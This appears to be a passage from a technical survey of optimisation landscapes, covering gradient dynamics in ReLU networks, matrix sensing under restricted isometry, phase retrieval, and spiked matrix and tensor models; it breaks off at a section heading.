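The dynamics of linear networks carry over to ReLU networks better than their landscape does. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks can also move from saddle to saddle under gradient flow on n orthonormal inputs. The incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron start with the same small size α.

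Near a saddle, a small neuron changes its direction quickly and its length slowly. It turns towards a weighted sum of the inputs that satisfy three conditions: the neuron was active on them at the start, their targets have the same sign as its outgoing weight, and the network doesn't fit them yet. Its length then grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the length of

D = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

with the sum running over those inputs. The first neuron to reach a noticeable size quickly fits all the inputs in its sum. The other neurons drop these inputs from their own sums, turn to a new direction and continue growing from the size they have already reached.

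Suppose there are four inputs with a target of 1, and two neurons with positive outgoing weights. Neuron A is active on inputs 1, 2 and 3, and neuron B on inputs 3 and 4. In units of log(1/α), the run goes as follows:

1. A grows at a rate of √3/4 ≈ 0.43 and B at √2/4 ≈ 0.35.
2. A reaches a noticeable size at time 1/0.43 ≈ 2.31 and fits inputs 1, 2 and 3.
3. B has only input 4 left, so its growth rate falls to 0.25.
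4. B reaches a noticeable size at time 3.04 instead of 2.83, and the loss drops to zero.

The growth rates play the same role as the singular values in a linear network, but they depend on which inputs each neuron is active on at the start, and so does the result. In this example, half the squared length of the final weights is √3 + 1 ≈ 2.73, whereas a single neuron active on all four inputs would have needed only 2. Town and colleagues prove that for networks of moderate width, with targets of similar size, this excess is at most a constant factor with high probability.

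In an experiment with six neurons and 64 inputs, the loss stayed almost constant for long periods and then dropped at the times the theory had predicted.

Spurious local minima exist in this setting too, as the one-neuron example demonstrates. The network never fits an input unless at least one neuron with the right sign is active on it at the start. A random neuron meets this condition for a given input with probability 1/4, so m neurons all miss the input with probability (3/4)ᵐ. With 64 inputs and six random neurons, about 11 inputs would be missed on average. With 30 neurons, the probability of missing any input is about one per cent. The bad minima still exist at this width, but training from a small random start rarely leads to them. The required number of neurons grows only like log n, where n is the number of inputs.

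This is the strongest support for the eigenvector picture in non-linear networks, because it describes the whole training run and not only the region around one saddle. But the theorem relies heavily on the inputs being perpendicular, because fitting one input then hardly disturbs the others. At most 784 images of 784 pixels can be mutually perpendicular, so the theorem does not cover the 60,000 handwritten digits from the first section. It does not cover Safran and Shamir's Gaussian inputs either, so the two results do not contradict each other.

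For deeper networks, Kumar and Haupt prove that near certain saddles, where the incoming and outgoing weights of some neurons are zero, small weights stay small for a long time while they converge in direction. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved close to another saddle of the same kind. When they wrote, no proof covered the whole training run of a deep network. They also developed the idea into a training method that adds neurons one at a time, setting the new weights to those that gradient flow would produce near a saddle.

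### Features from repeated eigendecompositions

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, go further and describe the early training of a deep non-linear network as one eigenvector problem per layer. Let z be the output of the previous layer for an input, and let y be its label, with the labels averaging zero. Each layer uses the matrix

M = the average of y·zzᵀ over the training data.

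M measures how strongly the squared size of a feature correlates with the label. Without the factor y, it would be the matrix that PCA uses on data with mean zero.

In an example with eight data points, four are (2, 3), (2, −3), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3), with label 1, and the other four are two copies each of (0, 3) and (0, −3), with label −1. The covariance matrix is diag(2, 9), so PCA picks the second coordinate, which contains no information about the label. But the leading eigenvector of M = diag(2, 0) picks the first coordinate, whose absolute value determines the label. A linear classifier would find no signal here, because neither coordinate correlates with the label.

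The procedure, Neural LoFi, treats one layer at a time:

1. Find the direction with the largest linear correlation with the label, and the eigenvectors of M with the largest absolute eigenvalues.
2. Project z onto these directions.
3. Mix the projections with random weights and apply a non-linear function. The result is the z of the next layer.

After the last layer, a linear classifier makes the prediction. The random mixing in step 3 matters because a feature that is complicated in terms of the original input can become simple in terms of the new z, where the next eigendecomposition can find it.

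A Taylor expansion for small weights connects the procedure with gradient descent. If the weights of each layer start much smaller than those of the layer before, the change in a neuron's weights w at each early step is approximately a fixed vector plus a multiple of Mw. Repeatedly adding the second term is again a power method. The multiple can be positive or negative depending on the random start, which is why the procedure ranks eigenvalues by absolute value.

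Dandi and colleagues compared Neural LoFi with networks trained layer by layer by gradient descent at distinguishing animals from vehicles in small photographs. With little data and few training steps, Neural LoFi had the lower test error for both fully connected and convolutional networks. This supports the idea that eigenvectors of M are useful features. It is weaker evidence that ordinary networks learn those features, because two methods can reach similar errors in different ways. However, Dandi and colleagues report that the features resemble those that gradient descent finds early in training. They propose Neural LoFi as a tractable substitute for the full dynamics, and their derivation covers only short times, before the layers begin to influence one another.

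All of these parallels depend on the size of the initial weights. When the initial weights are large, as Kumar and Haupt explain, they stay close to their starting values throughout training and the dynamics are almost linear. The network can still fit its data, but its hidden units hardly change, so it doesn't pass through a series of saddles, learning a new feature at each.

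## Matrix sensing and phase retrieval from limited measurements

The factorisation loss ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖² contains every entry of the matrix M. In matrix sensing, the matrix M* is unknown and we only have m numbers that depend on it,

bᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M*⟩,

where the Aᵢ are known matrices and ⟨A, M⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. A positive semidefinite d × d matrix of rank r has only about dr degrees of freedom, so far fewer than d² measurements may be enough to recover it. We look for a matrix X with r columns that minimises

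f(X) = (1/(2m)) Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ⟩ − bᵢ)².

When M* is fully observed, every spurious stationary point is a strict saddle. Whether this remains true with limited measurements depends on how much they distort the size of the error XXᵀ − M*.

### Restricted isometry

Let q(M) be the average of ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩² over the m measurements, which we can think of as the measured squared size of M. The measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property (RIP) with constant δ if

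(1 − δ)‖M‖² ≤ q(M) ≤ (1 + δ)‖M‖²

for every matrix M of rank at most 2r. (In this section, δ is this constant and not the eigengap.) The rank is 2r because the error XXᵀ − M* is a difference of two matrices of rank r. If δ is below 1, a non-zero error always has a positive measured size, so M* is the only matrix of rank r that fits all the measurements.

If the entries of the Aᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, q(M) has average ‖M‖² and is close to it for any fixed M. The RIP requires this closeness for all low-rank matrices at once. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (Ge, Jin and Zheng, 2017) cites a result that a constant times dr Gaussian measurements are enough. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one, that is a constant times 1,000 measurements, while the matrix has a million entries.

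### One descent direction

Ge, Jin and Zheng prove that a small δ rules out spurious local minima. They choose one direction at each stationary point and show that the loss curves downwards along it unless the point is a global minimum. The proof does not track how the stationary points move when measurements replace the full matrix.

Write M* = ZZᵀ. Multiplying Z on the right by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change M*, so we can choose the version of Z that is closest to X. With one column, this just means choosing the sign. Let D = X − Z and E = XXᵀ − M*. The argument then runs as follows:

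1. Moving from X to X + tD changes the error from E to E + t(E + DDᵀ) + t²DDᵀ.
2. At a stationary point, the slope of the loss along D is zero. Using this to eliminate the cross term between E and DDᵀ gives a curvature of q(DDᵀ) − 3q(E).
3. Because Z is as close to X as possible, ‖DDᵀ‖² is at most 2‖E‖².
4. By the RIP, the curvature is therefore at most 2(1 + δ)‖E‖² − 3(1 − δ)‖E‖² = −(1 − 5δ)‖E‖².

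If δ is below 1/5, this is negative whenever E is not zero, so every spurious stationary point is a strict saddle. With full observation, δ is zero, and the same four steps give another proof that the factorisation loss is benign.

Ge and colleagues state their theorem for δ = 1/10, which is small enough to give a quantitative version as well. Let σ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of M*. Wherever the gradient's norm is at most ε, either the curvature in some direction is below −0.2σ or X is within 20ε/σ of a solution. Perturbed gradient descent can therefore find an approximate solution in a polynomial number of steps. For asymmetric matrices, Ge and colleagues replace XXᵀ by UVᵀ and add the penalty ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖², which stops one factor from growing while the other shrinks. Their proof then needs δ = 1/20.

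Matrix completion, where each measurement reveals a single entry, does not satisfy the RIP, because q(M) is zero if M has only one non-zero entry and we don't observe it. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that M* is spread over many entries, and they penalise rows of X that are too long. The same direction D then works if the number of observed entries is of order r⁴d log d, with the other parameters fixed. Doubling the rank r multiplies this bound by 16.

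### A counterexample at one half

The value 1/5 comes from the proof, and the true threshold is higher. A family of 2 × 2 problems shows where the landscape changes. For a symmetric matrix with diagonal entries a and b and off-diagonal entry c, the squared size is

½(a + b)² + ½(a − b)² + 2c².

Suppose that the measurements multiply the first and third terms by 1 + δ and the second by 1 − δ. They then satisfy the RIP with constant δ. If M* = zzᵀ with z = (1, 0), the measured squared error is

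x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + (2 + 4δ)x₁²x₂² − 2x₁² − 2δx₂² + 1.

The point (0, √δ) is always stationary, although it is at right angles to z. The curvature there is 8δ along x₂ and 4(2δ − 1)(1 + δ) along x₁:

| δ | Stationary point | Measured squared error | Curvature towards z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0, 0.447) | 0.96 | −2.88 |
| 0.4 | (0, 0.632) | 0.84 | −1.12 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.707) | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | (0, 0.775) | 0.64 | 1.28 |

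The measurements give extra weight to the trace a + b. A vector in the wrong direction can still bring the trace closer to its correct value, and for δ above 1/2 this benefit is large enough to create a spurious local minimum. Three independent measurements determine all three entries of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, so the spurious minimum is due to the uneven weights alone, not to missing information.

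*How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* (Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues, 2018) gives the case δ = 1/2 as an example. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent from random starts failed on it 12 per cent of the time. The point is not strictly a local minimum, because the error falls along the curve x₂² = ½ − 2x₁², where it equals ¾ − 3x₁⁴. But this fall is only of fourth order, so a run that comes within a small distance s of the x₂-axis near this point takes a time of order 1/s² to leave, whereas the time at a strict saddle grows only like log(1/s). Zhang and colleagues also prove that any given vector can be a spurious local minimum of some rank-one problem that satisfies the RIP.

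*Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* (2019) extends the counterexample to every rank-one M* in any dimension, so no guarantee based only on the RIP can allow a constant of 1/2. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, prove that any constant below 1/2 is enough for every rank r, as long as the number of columns of X equals the rank of M*. Their result also covers non-symmetric matrices, and it needs neither the penalty nor the smaller constant of Ge and colleagues.

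Convex methods tolerate slightly more distortion. They search over all d × d matrices and penalise the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, to keep the rank low. They succeed for any constant below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Between 0.5 and 0.71, the factorised problem can have a spurious local minimum even when the convex method succeeds, but the convex method handles d² variables instead of dr.

### Phase retrieval is an eigenvector problem in the limit

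Detectors in optics and X-ray imaging usually record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. In the simplest real-valued model, we look for a vector x* from the measurements

yᵢ = (aᵢᵀx*)²,

where the aᵢ are known vectors with independent standard Gaussian entries. The sign of x* is lost, so the best possible answer is x* or −x*. Since (aᵢᵀx*)² = ⟨aᵢaᵢᵀ, x*x*ᵀ⟩, this is matrix sensing with rank-one measurement matrices. The squared-intensity loss is

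f(x) = (1/(2m)) Σᵢ ((aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ)².

The RIP is of little help here. The matrix M = a₁a₁ᵀ/‖a₁‖² has size one, but the first measurement alone contributes ‖a₁‖⁴/m ≈ d²/m to q(M), so the RIP fails unless m is at least of order d², the number of entries in the matrix.

With infinitely many measurements the loss is much simpler. The Gaussian averages are 3‖x‖⁴ for (aᵀx)⁴ and ‖x‖²‖x*‖² + 2(xᵀx*)² for (aᵀx)²(aᵀx*)², so the population loss is

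(3/2)‖x‖⁴ − xᵀ(‖x*‖²I + 2x*x*ᵀ)x + (3/2)‖x*‖⁴.

Up to a constant and a factor of 6, this is exactly the rank-one factorisation loss ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖² for the matrix

M = (‖x*‖²I + 2x*x*ᵀ)/3.

The leading eigenvalue of M is ‖x*‖², along x*, and all the others are ‖x*‖²/3. As before, the stationary points are the origin and the eigenvectors whose squared length equals their eigenvalue. Because all the smaller eigenvalues coincide, the saddles form a whole sphere. For ‖x*‖ = 1:

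| Stationary points | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −6 along x*, −2 in all other directions |
| Vectors orthogonal to x* with length 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 | 1.33 | −4 along x*, 4 along the vector itself, 0 otherwise |
| x* and −x* | 0 | 12 along x*, 4 in all other directions |

*The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (2019) gives the same saddles and negative curvature. For complex-valued signals, the smaller eigenvalues are half the leading one instead of a third. This agrees with the radius ‖x*‖/√2 in *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* (2016), the first analysis of the whole landscape.

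In high dimensions, a random starting vector x of length one is almost orthogonal to x*. *Escaping mediocrity* (2023) points out that the population gradient at such a point is about 4x, so the first steps only shorten x. A gradient step multiplies the component of x along x* by 1 + 6η(1 − ‖x‖²). This factor is 1 at the start and rises to 1 + 4η at the saddle sphere. Gradient descent therefore first approaches the saddles and then leaves them exponentially fast.

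### A spectral start

One can also avoid the saddles by starting close to x*. The matrix

Y = (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ

gives the most weight to measurement vectors that align with x* or −x*. To find its expectation, choose coordinates so that x* = (1, 0, …, 0). The average of a₁²aⱼaₖ, where the subscripts now denote entries of one Gaussian vector, is 3 if j = k = 1, 1 if j = k but both differ from 1, and 0 if j ≠ k. In general coordinates, the expectation of Y is

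‖x*‖²I + 2x*x*ᵀ,

the same matrix as in the population loss. Its leading eigenvector is x*/‖x*‖, with an eigenvalue three times as large as the others. The power method on this matrix reduces the tangent of the angle by a factor of three per step, so even in a million dimensions, seven steps from a typical random start bring the angle below 45 degrees. The average of the yᵢ estimates ‖x*‖² and so provides the length.

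With finitely many measurements, Y differs from its expectation by a sampling error. Let e be the largest absolute eigenvalue of this error, and let θ be the angle between x* and the leading eigenvector of Y. The Rayleigh quotient of the expected matrix at this eigenvector is at most 2e below its maximum. For ‖x*‖ = 1 the eigengap is 2, so the quadratic growth inequality from the section on the unit sphere gives sin²θ ≤ e. If e = 0.1, the angle is below 19 degrees, and a sharper argument would give a smaller bound.

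Large measurements can spoil this estimate. With d = 1,000 and m = 5,000, the largest yᵢ is typically about 14. The Rayleigh quotient of Y along the corresponding aᵢ is then about 14 × 1,000/5,000 + 1 = 3.8, whereas along x* it is only about 3. The leading eigenvector may therefore follow one unusual measurement instead of the signal. Truncated spectral methods, which Chi and colleagues cover in their survey, reduce the influence of such measurements. (The next section explains at what ratio of m to d an eigenvector begins to carry information about a signal.)

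Chi and colleagues describe the two-stage approach, which starts from a spectral estimate and refines it by gradient descent. Near x*, the Hessian of the population loss has eigenvalues between 4 and 12, so gradient descent with step size 1/12 reduces a small error by at least a third per iteration. The approach often takes time proportional to that of reading the data. It requires a suitable matrix Y for each new problem, but no theory about saddle points far from x*.

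### From the population loss to the sample

Without a special initialisation, we need to know whether the empirical loss is also benign. *Landscape Correspondence of Empirical and Population Risks in the Eigendecomposition Problem* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2021) gives conditions for the eigenvector problem, with the loss −½xᵀMx on the sphere. Where the norm of the population gradient is less than 0.2 times the eigengap, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at least 0.3 times the eigengap in absolute value. Every such point is therefore either in a strongly convex region or near a saddle, where the loss curves downward in at least one direction.

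Suppose that, everywhere on the sphere, the empirical and population gradients differ by at most half the first number, and the Hessians by at most half the second. Then each connected region of small population gradient that contains one population minimum also contains one empirical minimum. If the region contains only strict saddles, any empirical stationary points in it are also strict saddles. Both conditions hold if every eigenvalue of the sampling error is at most 0.075 times the eigengap in absolute value.

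For a single eigenvector, these conditions are stronger than necessary for a benign landscape. The empirical matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvector problem is benign however large the sampling error. The result of Li and colleagues is useful here because it matches the empirical minimum to the population minimum.

In phase retrieval, by contrast, the empirical loss is no longer an eigenvector problem, because the average of (aᵢᵀx)⁴ over a finite sample is not a multiple of ‖x‖⁴. Older transfer theorems did not apply because they required a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues, and on the saddle sphere the Hessian has d − 2 of them. *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* removes this restriction. Sampling errors may make the zero eigenvalues slightly positive or negative, but only large errors can remove a curvature of −4.

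However, the two Hessians can agree at every point only if the number of measurements m is at least of order d², because at x = a₁/‖a₁‖ the first measurement alone adds about 6d²/m to the curvature along x. *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval* (2022) avoids this requirement by dividing the space according to the angle to x* or −x*. At angles above about 53 degrees, every stationary point has a direction of negative curvature. At smaller angles, the only stationary points are in a region around the solutions, where the loss is strongly convex.

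According to *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (McRae, 2026), this kind of analysis needs on the order of d log d measurements. Numerical evidence suggests that the landscape is benign with only a constant multiple of d measurements, but the standard proofs fail at that number because the loss involves fourth powers of Gaussian numbers, which are occasionally very large.

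### Kinks can create local minima

Replacing the squares by absolute values makes the loss less sensitive to large measurements:

F(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ |(aᵢᵀx)² − (aᵢᵀx*)²|.

The population version of this loss is also benign. For ‖x*‖ = 1, *The nonsmooth landscape of phase retrieval* (2017) found the same arrangement of stationary points, with a saddle sphere of radius 0.4416. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) shows that these saddles are strict, with a curvature of about −1.6 towards x*. One might therefore expect the empirical loss to become benign as m grows, as it does for squared intensities.

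It doesn't. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed dimension d of at least 4, the probability that the empirical loss has a spurious local minimum stays above 0.136 as m goes to infinity. Their one-dimensional illustration is the function

−t² + c|t|,

where c is the average of m standard Gaussian numbers. The population version is −t², which has a maximum at zero. But c is positive with probability ½ for every m, and the term c|t| then dominates close to zero and creates a local minimum. With m = 10,000, a typical c is 0.01. The basin of this minimum extends only 0.005 in each direction, and its walls are 0.000025 high. More data make the basin smaller but no less likely to exist. A smooth sampling error could not do this, because it would change the curvature of −2 only slightly.

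In d dimensions, each measurement has a kink wherever aᵢᵀx equals aᵢᵀx* or −aᵢᵀx*. A spurious local minimum needs d kinks that meet at one point, which allows the following count:

1. Choosing d of the m measurements and a sign for each determines one candidate point. For a fixed pattern of signs, there are on the order of mᵈ candidates.
2. The population gradient is small enough only within a distance of about 1/√m from the saddle sphere. This restricts two coordinates, the component along x* and the length of the rest, so a fraction of about 1/m of the candidates qualify.
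3. At such a candidate, the slopes of the other m − d terms add up to a vector that fluctuates by about √m in each direction. The d kinks can only balance a sum of bounded size, which occurs with a probability of order m^(−d/2).

Multiplying these numbers gives the expected number of spurious local minima, m^(d/2 − 1), which grows in proportion to m when d = 4. A large average could come from rare samples with very many minima, so Wang and colleagues also bound the variance of the count to obtain the probability of 0.136. They had suspected that such minima exist but could not prove it until 2026, when ChatGPT proposed counting them in a thin tube around the saddle sphere and helped develop the proof.

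In simulations with d = 4 and between 12 and 64 measurements, more than half of the samples had a spurious local minimum. But such minima rarely trapped a subgradient method with random perturbations. With d = 100 and a start near the saddle sphere, the method recovered the signal at high rates once the number of measurements m exceeded about 4d. It's unclear why the method works better than the landscape suggests. The proof keeps d fixed as m grows, so it doesn't establish how common the minima are when both are large.

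Smoothing the kinks removes the problem. *Smoothed Robust Phase Retrieval* (2024) shows that, with little enough smoothing, the population loss again has only the origin, ±x* and a saddle sphere as stationary points. Wang and colleagues note that the empirical landscape is also benign if the amount of smoothing stays fixed as m grows. Kinks do not always cause trouble, since the absolute-error loss in the section on matrix factorisation has no spurious second-order stationary points when every entry is observed and none is corrupted.

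### Extra columns

Another remedy is to give X more columns than the rank of M* requires. To see why this can help, suppose that a small multiple of uuᵀ should be added to XXᵀ. Moving from X to X + tuvᵀ, where v is a unit vector with one entry per column, gives

XXᵀ + t(Xv uᵀ + u(Xv)ᵀ) + t²uuᵀ.

The last term is the desired change, but the middle term is a side effect that may raise the loss. If the columns of X are linearly dependent, we can choose v so that Xv = 0, and the side effect disappears. Otherwise, averaging over p perpendicular choices of v spreads the side effect over the p columns. McRae proves that every second-order stationary point satisfies the optimality condition of the corresponding convex problem up to an error proportional to 1/p.

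In phase retrieval, replacing the vector x with a matrix X changes (aᵢᵀx)² to ‖Xᵀaᵢ‖². For the squared-intensity loss, McRae showed in earlier work that using about log d columns reduces the required number of Gaussian measurements from d log d to a constant times d. McRae then studied the amplitude loss, which averages (‖Xᵀaᵢ‖ − √yᵢ)² and often works better in practice. This loss has kinks, but a constant number of columns is enough to make every second-order stationary point a good estimate. The proof requires at least two columns for real signals, and it is not known whether the original one-column version has spurious local minima.

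Real optical measurements are less random than Gaussian ones. In a coded diffraction pattern, a random mask modifies the signal before a Fourier transform, so each mask yields d correlated intensities. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* proves that about log d masks and log⁵(2d) columns give a benign landscape when there is no noise. The proof needs only a lower bound on q(XXᵀ − x*x*ᵀ), not the two-sided RIP. Because the measurement matrices and the candidates XXᵀ are all positive semidefinite, this bound can hold with far fewer than d² measurements even when XXᵀ has full rank. However, ignoring constants, log⁵(2d) exceeds d until d reaches about half a million. For smaller signals, the guarantee is no better than using d columns, which takes as much memory as the convex method.

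Extra columns can also help when the RIP fails for structural reasons. In *Doubling the dimension yields a benign landscape for the squared-stress*, Criscitiello (2026) studies how to recover n points in ℓ dimensions from all their pairwise distances by minimising the squared errors in the squared distances. The measurements distort sizes by a factor that grows with n, and spurious local minima can exist even with ℓ + 2 points. Extra dimensions let the points move around one another, which two points on a line cannot do. Criscitiello proves that 2(ℓ + 1) dimensions always give a benign landscape, or eight for points in three-dimensional space. The conjecture is that ℓ + 1 dimensions are enough when all the distances are available, but this fails as soon as one is missing. An eigendecomposition already solves the problem with all the distances, so the result matters mainly as a step towards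 problems with missing distances.

### When extra columns make things worse

For general matrix sensing, McRae and Zhang determine exactly how the RIP threshold changes with the number of columns. If M* has rank r* and X has r columns, the landscape is benign whenever the RIP constant for matrices of rank r + r* is below

1/(1 + √(r*/r)).

The threshold is 1/2 for r = r*, 2/3 for r = 4r* and 3/4 for r = 9r*. It rises with r, but the RIP constant may rise too, because the RIP must then hold for matrices of higher rank.

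McRae and Zhang construct measurements for which the constant rises too fast. These measurements preserve the size of a matrix except for its component along one matrix G, which they shrink. Half of the squared size of G lies along M*, and the other half is spread evenly over several directions perpendicular to M*. A search with few columns involves only low-rank matrices, which cannot align fully with G, so the distortion stays moderate.

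Suppose that M* has rank one, the second half of G is spread over four directions, and the measurements shrink squared sizes along G by a factor of 6. It is easier here to use the condition number, the largest ratio between the measured squared sizes of two matrices with size one and rank at most r + 1. The landscape is benign if this ratio is below 1 + 2√r:

| Columns r | Condition number | Threshold | Landscape |
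|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | Benign |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | Benign |
| 3 | 3.7 | 4.5 | Benign |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Has a spurious local minimum |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | No guarantee |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.9 | No guarantee |
| 7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | Benign |

With four columns, X can span all four wrong directions and have no component in the right one, and no small change then improves the fit. Adding columns to be safe can therefore create a spurious local minimum in a problem that had none.

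Ordinary Gaussian measurements gave a similar result. McRae and Zhang tried to recover a 50 × 51 matrix of rank two from 475 measurements, averaging over 50 random sets of measurements. The landscape appeared benign with two columns per factor, but spurious local minima appeared with slightly more columns and disappeared with many more. McRae and Zhang do not yet have a theory for this case.

Extra columns also call for caution because they can fit noise. Without regularisation, McRae and Zhang's error bound grows like √(r + r*). Penalising the squared sizes of the two factors, with a weight matched to the noise level, removes this growth and gives an error of the same order as the convex method's.

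The starting point may matter more than the landscape. McRae and Zhang cite results on gradient descent from small random weights, stopped after a carefully chosen number of steps. These results require the RIP only for ranks close to r*, even if X has many more columns. Gradient descent run this way could therefore avoid spurious local minima elsewhere in the landscape, although the proofs require much smaller RIP constants than the sharp thresholds above.

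## A signal hidden in noise, for matrices and tensors

In the last section, reaching the global minimum usually meant recovering the signal. With noisy data, the global minimum can be useless. The simplest example is the symmetric N × N matrix

M = ρvvᵀ + W,

where the unit vector v is the unknown signal, ρ is its strength, and W contains Gaussian noise with variance 1/N off the diagonal and 2/N on it. (The lower bound on queries in the section on leaving a saddle point used the same kind of matrix.) The maximum likelihood estimate of v is the leading eigenvector v₁ of M, so estimating the signal is an eigenvector problem.

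### The transition at ρ = 1

For large N, the eigenvalues of W fill the interval from −2 to 2, with density √(4 − λ²)/(2π). Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, find the top eigenvalue of M by adding the noise gradually. At time t the noise has variance t/N, and its eigenvalues end at 2√t. The top eigenvalue λ₁ starts at ρ. Eigenvalues repel one another, and the combined push of the noise eigenvalues gives

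dλ₁/dt = (λ₁ − √(λ₁² − 4t)) / (2t).

The solution is λ₁ = ρ + t/ρ. The edge of the noise, 2√t, reaches λ₁ at time ρ². The process stops at time 1, so if ρ is above 1, the top eigenvalue is still separate from the noise and equals ρ + 1/ρ. If ρ is below 1, the edge reaches it before the process stops, and the top eigenvalue ends at 2, the edge of the noise.

The overlap between v₁ and the signal follows from the same formula. A small increase h in ρ raises λ₁ by h(vᵀv₁)², so the squared overlap is the derivative of λ₁ with respect to ρ. This is 1 − 1/ρ² above the transition and zero below it:

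| Strength ρ | Top eigenvalue | Eigengap | Squared overlap | Angle between v₁ and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 1.1 | 2.009 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 65° |
| 1.5 | 2.167 | 0.167 | 0.56 | 42° |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 30° |
| 3 | 3.333 | 1.333 | 0.89 | 19° |

Probabilists call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. It occurs while the signal's own Rayleigh quotient is still below the largest that pure noise attains. For ρ = 1.5, the signal's quotient is about 1.5, and the leading eigenvector of pure noise has a quotient of 2. But v₁ combines the signal with a direction in which the noise reinforces it, and this combination has a quotient of 2.167.

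PCA has a similar transition at d/s² samples, where d is the dimension and s is the eigengap, as mentioned in the section on streaming data. For s = 0.5, the transition is at four samples per dimension. In phase retrieval, the critical ratio of measurements to dimensions also depends on how one truncates the large measurements.

### A benign landscape with a useless minimum

On the unit sphere, the loss −xᵀMx has the usual 2N stationary points for every ρ. The landscape is benign on both sides of the transition, but at ρ = 0.5 the global minimum contains almost no information about v. A better loss or algorithm would not help, because no method can even detect the signal below ρ = 1, as Gheissari, Grant and Yu (2026) point out in *Mixing times of Langevin dynamics for spiked matrix models*.

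The eigenvector result in the last section, which matched the minima of the population and empirical losses, is far from sharp here. It requires every noise eigenvalue to be at most 0.075 times the population eigengap, which is ρ in this model. So ρ must be at least about 27, although v₁ already carries information about the signal when ρ is just above 1.

Above the transition, the eigengap keeps the curvature at the minimum positive in every direction along the sphere. Below it, the eigengap closes as N grows, and the minimum has many almost flat directions.

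### Gradient flow from a random start

With a suitable unit of time, gradient flow on the sphere is

dx/dt = Mx − (xᵀMx)x.

It multiplies the coefficient of x along each eigenvector by exp(λᵢt) and rescales x to unit length, so it is a continuous version of the power method. From a random start, every squared coefficient is about 1/N. For very large N, the Rayleigh quotient at time t is therefore an average of the eigenvalues λ with weights proportional to exp(2λt).

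The number of eigenvalues within a small distance u of the upper edge is proportional to u^(3/2). At time t, the exponential weights suppress eigenvalues much more than 1/t below the edge. Averaging over the rest gives, for large t,

xᵀMx ≈ 2 − 3/(4t).

Below the transition, the excess loss is thus about 3/(4t), the same algebraic convergence that the section on the unit sphere found for a vanishing eigengap. For finite N, neighbouring eigenvalues at the edge are about N^(−2/3) apart, so gradient flow takes a time of order N^(2/3) to separate v₁ from its neighbours. The loss is nearly optimal long before that, but the solution contains no information about the signal.

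Above the transition, the limit of infinite N is misleading. The starting weight on v₁ is only 1/N, which vanishes in that limit, so gradient flow appears to stop at 2 and never reach λ₁. For finite N, this weight grows relative to the noise by a factor of about exp(2(λ₁ − 2)t), and v₁ dominates after a time of order

log N / (λ₁ − 2).

For ρ = 1.5 and N = 1,000,000, a typical run looks like this:

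| Time | Squared coefficient along v₁ | Rayleigh quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 1.93 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 2.05 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 2.14 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 2.16 |

Bonnaire and colleagues call the two parts of such a run the search phase and the convergence phase. During the search phase, the loss curve is almost the same as for pure noise. The squared coefficient reaches one half at about time 21. Squaring the dimension to a trillion delays this to about 58, while raising ρ to 2 at the original dimension brings it forward to about 8.

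Gradient flow can still recover the signal when some random noise is added to it. Gheissari and colleagues study this noisy version, called Langevin dynamics, in which a temperature sets the amount of noise. If the temperature is below ρ and ρ is large enough, the method goes from a random start to a substantial overlap with the signal v in a time of order log N, and the saddles cause no further delay. At temperatures above ρ, the method stays uncorrelated with v.

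In the worst case, however, a run starts near −v₁ and has to cross the equator, the set of points perpendicular to v₁, before it can reach v₁. At ρ = 30 and a temperature of ρ/2, the formula of Gheissari and colleagues gives a crossing time of about exp(0.15N), or roughly 10⁶⁶ for N = 1,000. This delay doesn't affect recovery because v₁ and −v₁ are equally good answers.

### From matrices to tensors

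A tensor of order k is an array whose entries have k indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order two. In tensor PCA, each entry is the product of k entries of v, multiplied by a strength r, plus Gaussian noise. For k = 3, the entry with indices i, j and l is r·vᵢvⱼvₗ plus noise. The maximum likelihood estimate of v maximises

f(x) = r(vᵀx)ᵏ + g(x)

over all unit vectors x, where g is the part due to noise. We scale the noise so that g(x) has variance 1/(2N) at every x. For k = 2, f is then half the Rayleigh quotient of M, and r = ρ/2.

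The crucial difference between matrices and tensors is at the equator, which now means the set of points perpendicular to the signal v. In high dimensions, almost every random start lies close to it. Let m = vᵀx be the overlap. Without noise, f is rmᵏ. For k = 2, f has a curvature of 2r towards v at m = 0, which gradient methods can use to escape. For k of at least 3, both the slope and the curvature are zero there, as with x² + y³ in the first section.

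### Counting stationary points

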